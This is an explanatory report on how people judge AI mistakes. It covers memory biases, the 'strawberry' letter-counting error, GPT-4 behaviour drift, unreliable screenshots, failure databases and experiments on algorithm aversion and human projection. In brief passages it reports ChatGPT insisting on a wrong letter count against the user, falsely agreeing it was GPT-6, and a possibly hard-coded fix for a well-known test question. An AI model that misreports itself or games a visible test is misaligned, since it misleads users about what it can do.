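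A third experiment tested whether the feeling of difficulty was responsible. All 78 participants listened to meditation music while they searched their memories. The researchers told some that the music helped people remember assertive moments, and others that it helped with unassertive ones. A woman who struggled to list assertive moments could blame the music if she had been told it helped with unassertive ones. When women could attribute the ease or difficulty of the task to the music, those who listed twelve assertive moments rated themselves as more assertive than those who listed six (4.8 and 3.9 out of 9). When they couldn't, those who listed twelve rated themselves as less assertive (4.5 and 5.6), which was the original pattern.

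Other studies found similar effects. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) found that people who had recalled twelve childhood events rated their childhood memory as worse than people who had recalled four did. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people listed either three or eight of their habits that raised their risk of heart disease. Those with no family history of the disease felt less vulnerable if they had listed eight habits than if they had listed three.

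Two different questions could push the same person, with the same experience of AI, towards opposite conclusions. If asked whether AI ever gives stupid answers, they immediately think of the rocks, and errors seem common. If asked to name ten mistakes that a chatbot has made for them, they get stuck after three and may conclude that it hardly ever makes any. Getting stuck is poor evidence that a system is reliable, because the office worker with twenty wrong dates would get stuck too. The music experiment suggests that people who know that similar errors blur together may be less inclined to treat the difficulty as a sign that errors are rare, because they have another explanation for it.

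#### Does the effect replicate?

*Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (Weingarten and Hutchinson, 2017) combined 263 studies that asked people for few or many examples. In studies designed to repeat the standard effect, the average correlation between the number of examples requested and people's judgments was 0.25, a medium-sized effect. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results over negative ones reduced the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.19. Differences in how easy the task felt accounted for only a third to a half of the effect.

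A reanalysis on a psychologist's blog, Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), gave larger studies more weight, and the estimated effect fell to almost zero. In a newer collection of 128 published tests, 83% had reported a significant result. By the blog's statistical estimate, only about 8% of all the tests researchers had run would have done so, presumably because most tests without a significant result went unpublished. An attempt to replicate the assertiveness experiment on a large national sample had also failed.

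Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated the assertiveness experiment with 661 people, many times the original number, and found no effect on how assertive people thought they were. They also ran three studies that asked eyewitnesses for either a few or many reasons for identifying a suspect, or for a few or many examples of a strong or weak memory. In three of the four studies, people found the longer task harder, as expected, but the difficulty didn't change their judgments.

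The effect may still exist for some kinds of judgment. The blog Replication Index identifies a few articles with stronger evidence, including one on how people judge their own memory and one on how they judge a shop's prices. In the shop study, people asked to recall a few cheap products rated the shop as less expensive than people asked to recall many did. The blog suggests that most people have a settled view of their own personality but not of a shop's prices. A lay observer's view of how often AI makes mistakes may also be unsettled, in which case struggling to list failures could affect it. Committed enthusiasts and critics would probably change their minds less, since Weingarten and Hutchinson found smaller effects among people with strong existing attitudes.

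There is better evidence that one vivid failure can make errors seem common, because this effect doesn't depend on how people interpret a feeling of difficulty. In the experiment with famous names, people may have relied on how easily the names came to mind or on which names they remembered. In either case, a memorable AI failure would distort people's estimates of how often AI fails.

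## Why recorded failures go out of date and are hard to cite

A screenshot of an AI failure preserves details that people forget, but the company behind the system may change it within weeks, so a genuine example may no longer be true of the same product by the time someone cites it. Most screenshots also leave out information that someone else would need to repeat the test.

### The "strawberry" error

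In 2024, most chatbots answered "two" when people asked how many Rs are in "strawberry", which has three. The usual explanation is that language models don't receive text as letters. Software first cuts the text into fragments called tokens and replaces each one with a number. GPT-4o's software cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", according to *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The number for "berry" doesn't show that the fragment contains two Rs, so the model has to learn this from its training text.

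*A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround in which the user first asks for a list of the letters in the word and then asks how many Rs are in the list. GPT-4 and GPT-4o got the answer right with this method.

Tokens are probably only part of the cause. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, points out that "strawberry" is a very common word, so models should know its tokens well. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in words, found that counting accuracy was more closely related to how often the letter occurred than to how the software had split the word. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that small models improved at letter counting by 14.8% when they received each token's spelling as well as its number. Models seem to have trouble both knowing the letters and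 keeping count of them.

The error spread widely in August 2024. *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes an exchange from Inc. magazine in which the user spelled out the word and counted three Rs. ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of making it seem like three, but that there were still two. OpenAI was then working on a model code-named Strawberry, which it released as o1-preview. That model wrote out its reasoning before answering and got the question right, but took about 22 seconds.

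By December 2024, the ordinary GPT-4o could answer it too. The same blog's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* reports that GPT-4o then tried to count the Es in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence and got three of its first ten words wrong. In November 2025, *Spelling Bee* found that leading models answered the original question correctly but failed on slight variants. Gemini failed when the question included an extra R in "strawberry" and a distracting parenthesis. A month later, Dataconomy (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 was still answering "two". Both reports may be right, since they could describe different versions or different randomly sampled answers.

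On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that ChatGPT could "at long last" count the Rs in "strawberry". Users immediately tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one of them got the answer "one". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) got "two" from GPT-5.5. Both TechRadar and 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* raised the possibility that OpenAI had hard-coded the answer for "strawberry". The *Spelling Bee* paper had already published screenshots from January as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the strawberry question. OpenAI could have corrected the strawberry answer in this way without fixing the general problem of miscounting letters.

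Other letter-counting errors lasted longer. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs found Google's AI Overviews still claiming that there are Ps in "Google". In September, a video went viral in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three Es in "seventeen", which has four, and gave the same answer again after spelling the word aloud. As of late 2026, the claim that leading models can't count the Rs in "strawberry" is out of date, but a leading company's product was still miscounting letters in September.

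### Changes behind the same name

An answer that was right can also become wrong. Complaints that GPT-4 was getting worse spread in 2023, a few months after its release. OpenAI had kept dated copies, called snapshots, of the March and June versions, so researchers could check. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave both versions the same questions.

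In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime, meaning divisible only by itself and 1. In the first version of the paper, 97.6% of its answers were correct in March and 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* repeated these figures. But all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without being able to test a number.

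Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers, which aren't prime. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing and that the default guess had changed.

Chen and his co-authors then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so its score was close to what a coin would get. The March score looks like real skill, but about 67% of the composite numbers in the range are even or end in 5. A model that called these composite and everything else prime would score

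(100% + 67%) / 2 ≈ 84%.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 looked only at the last digit, but that would explain why Narayanan and Kapoor, who had left out composite numbers with small factors, found no skill. The paper also quotes a March answer with the false claim that 4,323 isn't divisible by 3.

The model's behaviour did change. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters per answer and the June version wrote about four, usually just "No". Its accuracy also fell from 83.6% to 35.2% on a counting puzzle where the answer wasn't a simple yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model's capabilities stay much the same after its main training, but later adjustments change which ones it uses for a given prompt. Whether the model has lost a capability or stopped using it may not matter much to a user whose prompt no longer works.

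In a July 2023 blog post, the programmer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 had got worse and thought people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He objected more to the lack of release notes, which left users unable to find out what had changed. Newer models can still change without users knowing how. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can reassign to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

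### Why a screenshot is hard to check

Someone who repeats a question from a screenshot and gets a sensible answer can't tell whether the company has fixed the error, because the first answer may have been an unlucky random pick. In *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*, Marcus and Ernest Davis report that the question "What will be the gender of the first US President?" had produced right answers, wrong answers and refusals to engage. Even with the randomness turned down almost to zero, the versions that Chen and his co-authors tested gave different answers to the same question in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

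The screenshot may also come from a different model than it appears to. In the "seventeen" video, ChatGPT agreed that it was running GPT-6. According to *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026), an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode used an older model called GPT-Live-1, which could pass hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. Asking a chatbot which model it is, then, isn't a reliable way to find out.

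Earlier messages can affect an answer too, and a screenshot may leave them out. In January 2023, a ChatGPT user reported that the chatbot had concluded, after a long conversation, that the universe contains no bacon. Someone who saw only that conclusion and asked about bacon in a new conversation would probably not get the same answer. A user can also tell a chatbot to answer the next question wrongly, then crop the instruction out of the screenshot.

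Some screenshots of AI errors are fake, including some of Google's AI Overviews in 2024. Repeating the question rarely exposes a fake, because a real error may also disappear after an update or because the model happens to give a different answer. A link to the full conversation on the company's website is easier to check, if the user has shared one.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, ran into several of these problems with a much more careful test. From February 2026, its reporters asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT about claims they were about to fact-check. In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, such as calling an AI-generated picture of a broken plane window real. It used the companies' developer interfaces (APIs) because it couldn't tell which versions people were getting in the apps. OpenAI objected that this wasn't the normal ChatGPT experience. Google said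 the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google tested them.

But Google ran its retest after the errors, and Full Fact had seen several chatbots give corrected answers that cited its newly published articles. A correct answer in the retest doesn't show what a user would have seen on the website on the day the false claim appeared. Google's complaint about old models is fair for two of the three models Full Fact used, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to the current generation and also made errors.

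### Collections of failures

Several people and organisations have tried to collect AI failures in one place. Marcus and Davis started a public collection in January 2023 because reports were scattered across social media and outsiders couldn't see whatever records OpenAI kept. Anyone could contribute by giving the model's name, a short description, the text or a screenshot, and an email address for verification. Nearly a hundred entries arrived in the first five days. Contributors didn't have to give the date of the conversation, the exact version or the number of attempts, and most of the early entries name the model only as "ChatGPT". The collection also left out successes, as Marcus and Davis acknowledged.

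Other collections from that winter soon stopped growing. On 2 January, giuven95 (2023) began collecting examples in *Failure archive for ChatGPT and similar models* on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The listing shows no changes after 7 April 2023. *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (2023), a research paper that sorts errors into eleven categories, was last revised on 3 April. Both are useful for the history of ChatGPT, but they can't show what current models get wrong.

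Two larger projects record incidents, meaning events in which AI caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public, mostly news articles, and editors review them before publication. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. Readers can use both to find out what happened and who reported it, but news articles seldom give the prompt or settings. Most silly answers harm nobody, so neither project records them. Sean McGregor, who leads the AI Incident Database, commented under Marcus's announcement that his team was preparing a way to collect large numbers of similar incidents without full editing.

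The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin applies a stricter rule to his database of court filings in which AI invented material, usually references to cases that don't exist. Each entry requires a legal decision confirming that AI invented the material, as Willison (2025) noted. An early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. A copy of Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* from May 2026 lists 1,455 cases. By 12 October there were 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal software. Each entry leads to a public document, which makes this the easiest of the collections to cite. But judges have little reason to record the prompt or the model's version, because they want to know whether the cited case exists.

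A similar British tracker reached 100 cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). It counts suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total isn't comparable with Charlotin's.

The newsletter Indicator publishes a hand-picked yearly list of notable AI failures. The 2025 list has about 35 entries, most of them a sentence or two with a link. In one, Google's AI Overviews explained made-up idioms such as "never wash a rabbit in a cabbage" as if they were real. The list leaves out deliberate misuse, scams and cases of self-harm. It includes cases of people, such as the podcaster Joe Rogan, believing AI-generated videos, which are failures of human judgement rather than wrong answers from a chatbot.

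The survey by Song and colleagues collects failure modes from published research. It sorts them by the kind of reasoning involved (intuitive, formal or about the physical world) and by whether the weakness is fundamental, limited to certain applications, or a matter of inconsistent answers. It discusses causes and possible remedies for each mode, and the accompanying list of papers on GitHub is meant to keep growing. The survey explains more about why models fail than any of the other collections. However, failures appear in it late, because researchers first have to test a model and publish the results, and Song and colleagues then have to find the study.

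### Counts without a base rate

The 50% growth in Charlotin's total between May and October 2026 doesn't show that chatbots invented more cases, though a news story could easily report it that way. For a case to enter the database, a chatbot has to invent something, a user has to file it without checking, someone has to notice, a court has to confirm it in a decision, and Charlotin has to find the decision. A change at any of these steps changes the count. If courts went from noticing one fake citation in five to two in five, the number of new cases would double even if chatbots and their users behaved as before.

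We also can't tell from the total who is most likely to make the mistake. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. To compare them with lawyers, we would need to know how many people in each group use AI for their filings.

Press reports have the same problem, and an editor must also find the error interesting. Many errors never lead to a complaint. *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analyzed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that the user gave no clear sign of a problem in 79% of the failures. A collection that depends on users to report errors will miss most failures of this kind.

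Researchers can measure an error rate if they choose the questions themselves and count every answer. A 2025 study did this for legal research tools and found that the tools produced false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Full Fact also chose its own questions, but it published the number of major errors without the number of answers. The rate would be about 20% if 39 errors came from 200 answers, but about 2% if they came from 2,000.

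### Fixed, manageable and lasting failures

A reader of an old example mostly wants to know whether to worry about it today. One way to tell is to sort failures into three groups. A failure is *fixed* if current versions no longer make the error, even when the details of the question change. It is *manageable* if it still happens but users have a practical way to prevent or catch it. It is *lasting* if it has persisted through several generations of models and nobody has a reliable remedy.

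The "strawberry" letter-counting question seems fixed only in its original wording. The failure still appeared in April 2026 when "cranberry" was included, so it didn't meet the definition of "fixed". Letter counting in general seems manageable because users can ask for the letters one at a time, but this doesn't always work. Voice mode spelled out "seventeen" and still gave the wrong total.

Invented court cases fit more than one group. They have appeared in filings every year since 2023, so the failure has lasted. It is also manageable for anyone who looks up each case before filing, and Hicks describes free tools for doing so. These tools can confirm that a case exists, but an argument that subtly harms the client is harder to catch. Whether a failure is manageable depends on the user as well as the model, because a law firm can check every reference, while someone without a lawyer may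 not know they need to.

"Lasting" is the riskiest label, because it is partly a prediction. When Marcus and Davis announced their collection, ChatGPT couldn't reliably count to four or do one-digit arithmetic in a simple word problem. Someone could reasonably have called these weaknesses lasting, since earlier models had them too, but AI systems now prove major theorems. When Song and colleagues call a weakness fundamental, they mean it comes from the design or training of present models, and developers can change both.

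A fix isn't always permanent either, as GPT-4's shorter answers in June 2023 showed. Each label needs a date and a model version, and someone has to retest the failure when the model changes. The labels also work better for types of failure than for single answers. Google removed the advice about eating rocks from AI Overviews within days, but a year later the feature was explaining the meaning of made-up proverbs.

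### What a citable report needs

A report of an AI failure is worth citing if a stranger could repeat the test and compare the results. For this, it has to give

- the exact prompt, including any earlier messages and instructions
- the model's version, and whether the tester used an app or a developer connection
- the date
- the settings, such as the level of randomness, web search and the amount of reasoning
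- the number of runs
- the number of failures.

In their articles about ChatGPT's announcement in April 2026, TechRadar found that ChatGPT still recommended walking to the car wash, while 9to5Google reported that it now answered correctly. TechRadar named the model, GPT-5.5, but only paraphrased the question, and 9to5Google quoted a version of the question but didn't name the model. Neither said how many times it had asked. The results could differ because of the wording, the version or chance, and nobody can now find out which.

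Chen and his co-authors documented their test much better. They used dated snapshots of the models, stated the randomness setting, and published all their prompts and the models' answers. They still made a mistake in choosing which numbers to test, but the published data allowed Narayanan and Kapoor to find it within days and run the missing half of the test.

A result shows more when it comes from more runs. A perfect score on 20 runs can't rule out a fairly high failure rate, because a model that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering correctly all 20 times. For a perfect score on 100 runs, the corresponding failure rate is 3%.

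A good report can still be short. Here is an example with invented numbers: "On 28 April 2026, GPT-5.5 in the ChatGPT app, with default settings and a new conversation each time, gave a wrong answer to 'How many r's are in cranberry?' in 14 of 20 runs." If the report linked to the 20 conversations, readers could check the count, and anyone who repeated the test a year later would know which model, app and settings the original result came from.

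## Judging AI by what people find easy or hard

*Human projection* is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. Someone who makes this assumption judges a chatbot as they would judge a plumber. If a plumber can't find the tap that shuts off the water, most people would hesitate to let them repair the boiler. If the plumber fails to repair a rare old boiler, people judge them less harshly, because many good plumbers would fail too. This works for plumbers because people who can do the hard jobs in a trade can nearly always do the easy ones. It can easily be wrong for AI, whose jagged frontier means that it can do some tasks people find hard and still fail at some they find easy.

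### Trust after an easy mistake

Psychologists studied this kind of judgement long before chatbots. In 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson published two experiments in which people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants, the aid failed only on difficult trials. For others, it failed on trials that people find easy. This second group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials, where they had most to gain from its help, so they performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

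*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) suggests that people use their own eyesight as a guide to what a machine can see. In the first experiment, 33 people watched image sequences in which a simulated AI was supposed to mark everyone near a railway line, and rated its work from 0 to 100. The average rating was 95 when the AI marked everyone. It fell by 29 points, to 66, when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, and by another 12, to 54, when it missed someone in plain view.

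The same participants cared even more about where the missed person was. For people who were hard to see, the average rating was 36 if the person was on the track close to the train, and 82 if they were far away and clear of the track. Participants seem to have held the AI to the standard of a train driver, even though the instructions had said that it could only detect people and couldn't assess danger.

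### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

A driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late will probably shrug it off. If a GPS had suggested the detour, the driver might stop trusting the GPS. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey use this example in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) to explain why people often choose a human forecaster over an algorithm that forecasts better. They argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

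In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical formula made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the formula's predictions for 15 students along with the true results, some made their own predictions and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the formula's predictions or their own would determine their bonus in the next round. Those who had seen the formula's predictions were less likely to choose the formula, even though it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions.

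The result was similar when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, though their errors were almost twice as large as the formula's. It also held when people chose between the formula and another participant. Across the studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the formula do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people had expected far too much of the formula. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no predictions thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when the true number was six. Those who had seen it work estimated about 15, which was still too high. But people also overestimated themselves, expecting 17 exact answers when the true number was about two. Seeing the formula's errors left participants about equally confident in the formula and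 in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them guess again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

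weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

The average was 0.45 for advice from an algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on the algorithm's advice but only to 149 on other people's. People showed the same preference when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). The researchers also asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to human advice.

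The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that their participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and that people in the earlier studies who hadn't seen any mistakes also tended to choose the algorithm. People seem to start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it sharply when they see errors. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and experienced forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can usually modify what they get by editing a draft or asking for another.

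These experiments used simple statistical methods that did one job. A user who had watched the formula predict 15 students' results had a fair idea of how it would do on the next ten. A chatbot attempts thousands of jobs, so its users also have to decide which of its mistakes are relevant to the job at hand.

### A model of human projection

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) presents a mathematical model of how people might judge AI by what humans find easy or hard. In the model, an observer assumes that every person or AI has a single level of ability, θ, and that every task has a difficulty, δ. The observer's estimate of the chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The model also assumes that failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easier, and that success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is harder.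 Examiners use similar models to score students on standardised tests.

None of this is a mistake when the observer is judging people. The trouble comes from the difficulty that the observer assigns to a task when an AI attempts it:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The number λ (lambda) measures how much an observer projects human difficulty onto AI. At 1, the observer assumes that exactly the same tasks are hard for AI as for people, and at 0, the observer knows which tasks are hard for AI and ignores how hard they are for people.

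Dreyfuss and Raux show how λ could depend on what the observer knows. Suppose that someone starts by assuming that a task is about as hard for AI as for people, with a typical gap of σ<sub>H</sub> between the two. They then get a clue about its true difficulty for AI, with a typical error of σ<sub>s</sub>. The best way to combine the assumption with the clue gives

λ = σ<sub>s</sub>² / (σ<sub>s</sub>² + σ<sub>H</sub>²).

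If the clue's typical error is twice the typical gap, λ is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, so human difficulty accounts for most of the estimate. On this account, lay observers project more than specialists because their clues are worse, not because they reason badly.

An example with invented numbers shows how much projection can matter. Suppose that a chatbot is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that it fails a task most people find easy. An observer who projects might assume that a weak system fails such tasks 20% of the time and a strong one 1% of the time. The chance that this chatbot is weak is then

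0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%.

Now suppose that human difficulty is irrelevant to AI, and that a weak system fails 50% of all tasks and a strong one 10%. The same failure makes the chance that the chatbot is weak

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 83%.

In both cases, the failure is evidence that the chatbot is weak, but the observer who projects gives it only a 5% chance of being strong, when the correct figure is 17%.

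The same method works for hard tasks. If the observer assumes that a weak system fails these 90% of the time and a strong one 50%, the chance that the chatbot is strong, starting from 50%, becomes:

| What the observer sees | With projection | If human difficulty is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on an easy task | 5% | 17% |
| Failure on a hard task | 36% | 17% |
| Success on an easy task | 55% | 64% |
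| Success on a hard task | 83% | 64% |

Projection therefore makes people judge AI too harshly when it fails at easy tasks, too leniently when it fails at hard ones, and too favourably when it succeeds at hard ones. Raux said in an interview for MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025) that people overreact both to success on hard tasks and to mistakes on easy ones. For example, someone who reads that AI has proved a famous theorem may trust it too readily to add up their expenses.

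### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people had little to do with their difficulty for AI. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and gave them to adults online. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. They also gave the problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and failed about as often on the easiest problems as on the hardest.

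In the main experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular problems correctly, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. Participants had to solve each problem themselves before making their estimate, so they had a good sense of how hard it was.

On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on problems people find easy and underestimated it on problems people find hard. Their estimates for people fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. This could mean that participants only partly assumed that problems hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT, but the researchers suspect that participants thought machines were better at mathematics. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, estimates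 for people fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

The next part of the experiment measured what people learned from a single result. In this part, 809 participants judged ChatGPT and 231 judged people. Participants estimated the chance of success on a hard problem, saw a success or failure on a different problem, and revised their estimate. As the model predicts, failure on an easy problem lowered estimates more than failure on a hard one, and success on a hard problem raised them more than success on an easy one.

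For ChatGPT, the effect was much smaller after failures. If two problems differed in difficulty by 70 percentage points, the results imply that the shift in people's estimates would differ by about 11 points after a success (0.164 × 70) and about 5 points after a failure (0.076 × 70). This is possibly because participants were always predicting performance on a hard problem. They may have thought a failure on a simple sum was barely relevant to that problem, even if it reflected badly on ChatGPT's general ability. The experiment is therefore better evidence that success on hard problems impresses people than that failure on easy ones puts them off.

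ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and current models would probably get nearly all of these school problems right. People who expected a current model to struggle with the hardest problems would still be too pessimistic, but they would be roughly right about the easy ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people reason than of how wrong they are today. Their reasoning may also have changed since December 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for only about a year.

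### Deciding when to use AI

Projection can lead people to use AI too much as well as too little. Someone who believes in a single level of ability and sees AI beat people at hard problems will conclude that it also beats them at easy ones. In the mathematical model, an observer who projects completely ends up using AI for both of two kinds of task or for neither, even when using it for only one would work best.

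Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 117 participants, who assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either an AI or a random person. After each choice, they saw whether it had succeeded. Half the problems were grade-school level and half were high-school level. People were right 78% of the time on the grade-school problems and 23% of the time on the high-school ones, while the AI was right 66% of the time on both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones, with an expected score of 14.4 out of 20 (7.8 + 6.6). The expected score from using the AI for everything was 13.2.

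For 59 of the participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a humanlike logo and wrote out its example answers as if typing. The other 58 saw the same system presented as a "black box", with no name or human reference. In the Morgan group, 34% chose AI for all 20 problems, compared with 15% in the black box group. The best choice was also more common with the black box (73%) than with Morgan (55%). Participants who worked with Morgan seem to have missed that it did no better on easy problems than on hard ones because they judged it more like a person.

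An earlier round with 309 people makes the result less clear. As predicted, fewer people chose AI for everything with the black box, but no more of them made the best choice. The researchers thought that many had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so in the second round they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". That is a plausible fix, but it means that only the second, smaller round showed better decisions. The black box also made people expect less of the AI from the start, which could have reduced its use without any change in projection. When the researchers adjusted for these expectations, people with the black box were still less likely to choose AI for everything.

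### Reasonable and unreasonable misunderstandings

The third test used a real chatbot called Dewey, which answers questions about pregnancy and young children on the website ParentData. Dewey picked the best match for each user's question from a set of answers that staff had checked in advance. When it failed, it usually gave good advice on the wrong subject.

Some of these misunderstandings look more human than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install the seat is no help, but a person might have misheard the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless and much stranger. Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations like this. Other parents had rated the two answers in each pair equally useless, but had judged one to be a much more reasonable misunderstanding.

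They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three conversations in which Dewey had been helpful and two in which it hadn't. Half of the parents saw unhelpful answers that were reasonable misunderstandings, and the rest saw unreasonable ones. Trust fell in both groups, but 75% further among parents who saw the unreasonable answers. When offered a link either to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen reasonable errors chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6 people) used it. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

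Both groups judged the same chatbot, so a difference in its quality can't explain the gap between them. But the parents didn't necessarily reason badly. Someone who knows nothing about how Dewey works could sensibly take advice on baby food as a sign that it hardly understands questions. For this reason, Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. People can use human difficulty to make a quick first guess about an unfamiliar system, whereas learning task by task is slower and could delay useful adoption. How well the guess works depends on how closely the AI's difficulties match people's.

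Raux also suggests that companies training chatbots could give extra weight to avoiding the mistakes that most damage trust, instead of only raising the average quality of answers. This would make sense for a good system that people avoid because of a few strange errors, but it could also make a system look better than it is. If OpenAI did hard-code the number of Rs in "strawberry", people who project human difficulty onto AI would have raised their opinion of ChatGPT by more than the fix justified.

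### An experiment that found no clear difference

Anthis and colleagues tested whether failures on easy tasks also put people off when their own money is at stake. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. The tool failed one, three or five times. Some participants saw it fail only on the simplest diagrams, and others saw it fail only on the most complex ones.

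Participants then looked at new diagrams and bid on each for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, it makes sense to bid exactly what the chance seems worth, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a good price.

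People bid less after seeing more failures, as the researchers expected. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. But whether the tool had failed on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. People bid $0.23 on average after seeing it fail on easy ones and $0.25 after seeing it fail on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.16).

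Two other results from the same experiment do fit human projection. Participants answered general questions about AI, such as whether it makes them more productive, before and after the task, and their answers became less favourable after easy failures than after hard ones. And among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy failures bid significantly less than those who had seen five hard ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs to be replicated. But this group comes closest to the lay observers who know AI only from a few examples, and it has the least information about which tasks are hard for AI.

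#### Why the results differ

The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of the size that Dreyfuss and Raux found. Anthis and colleagues chose a sample size that would probably detect a difference of about five cents. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered estimates by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, a 5-point drop in the chance of winning $0.50 lowers the best bid by 2.5 cents. That would be about as large as the effect of seeing two more failures.

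Bids also seem to respond only weakly to changes in belief. The tool succeeded nine times out of ten for people who saw one failure and five times out of ten for those who saw five. If participants had taken these rates as the chance of success and bid accordingly, their bids would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25, but they fell by only $0.06. Participants had to write the descriptions themselves when they used the tool, so some may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool. If bids reflect only part of a change in belief, a small difference between the effects of easy and hard failures would be even harder to detect.

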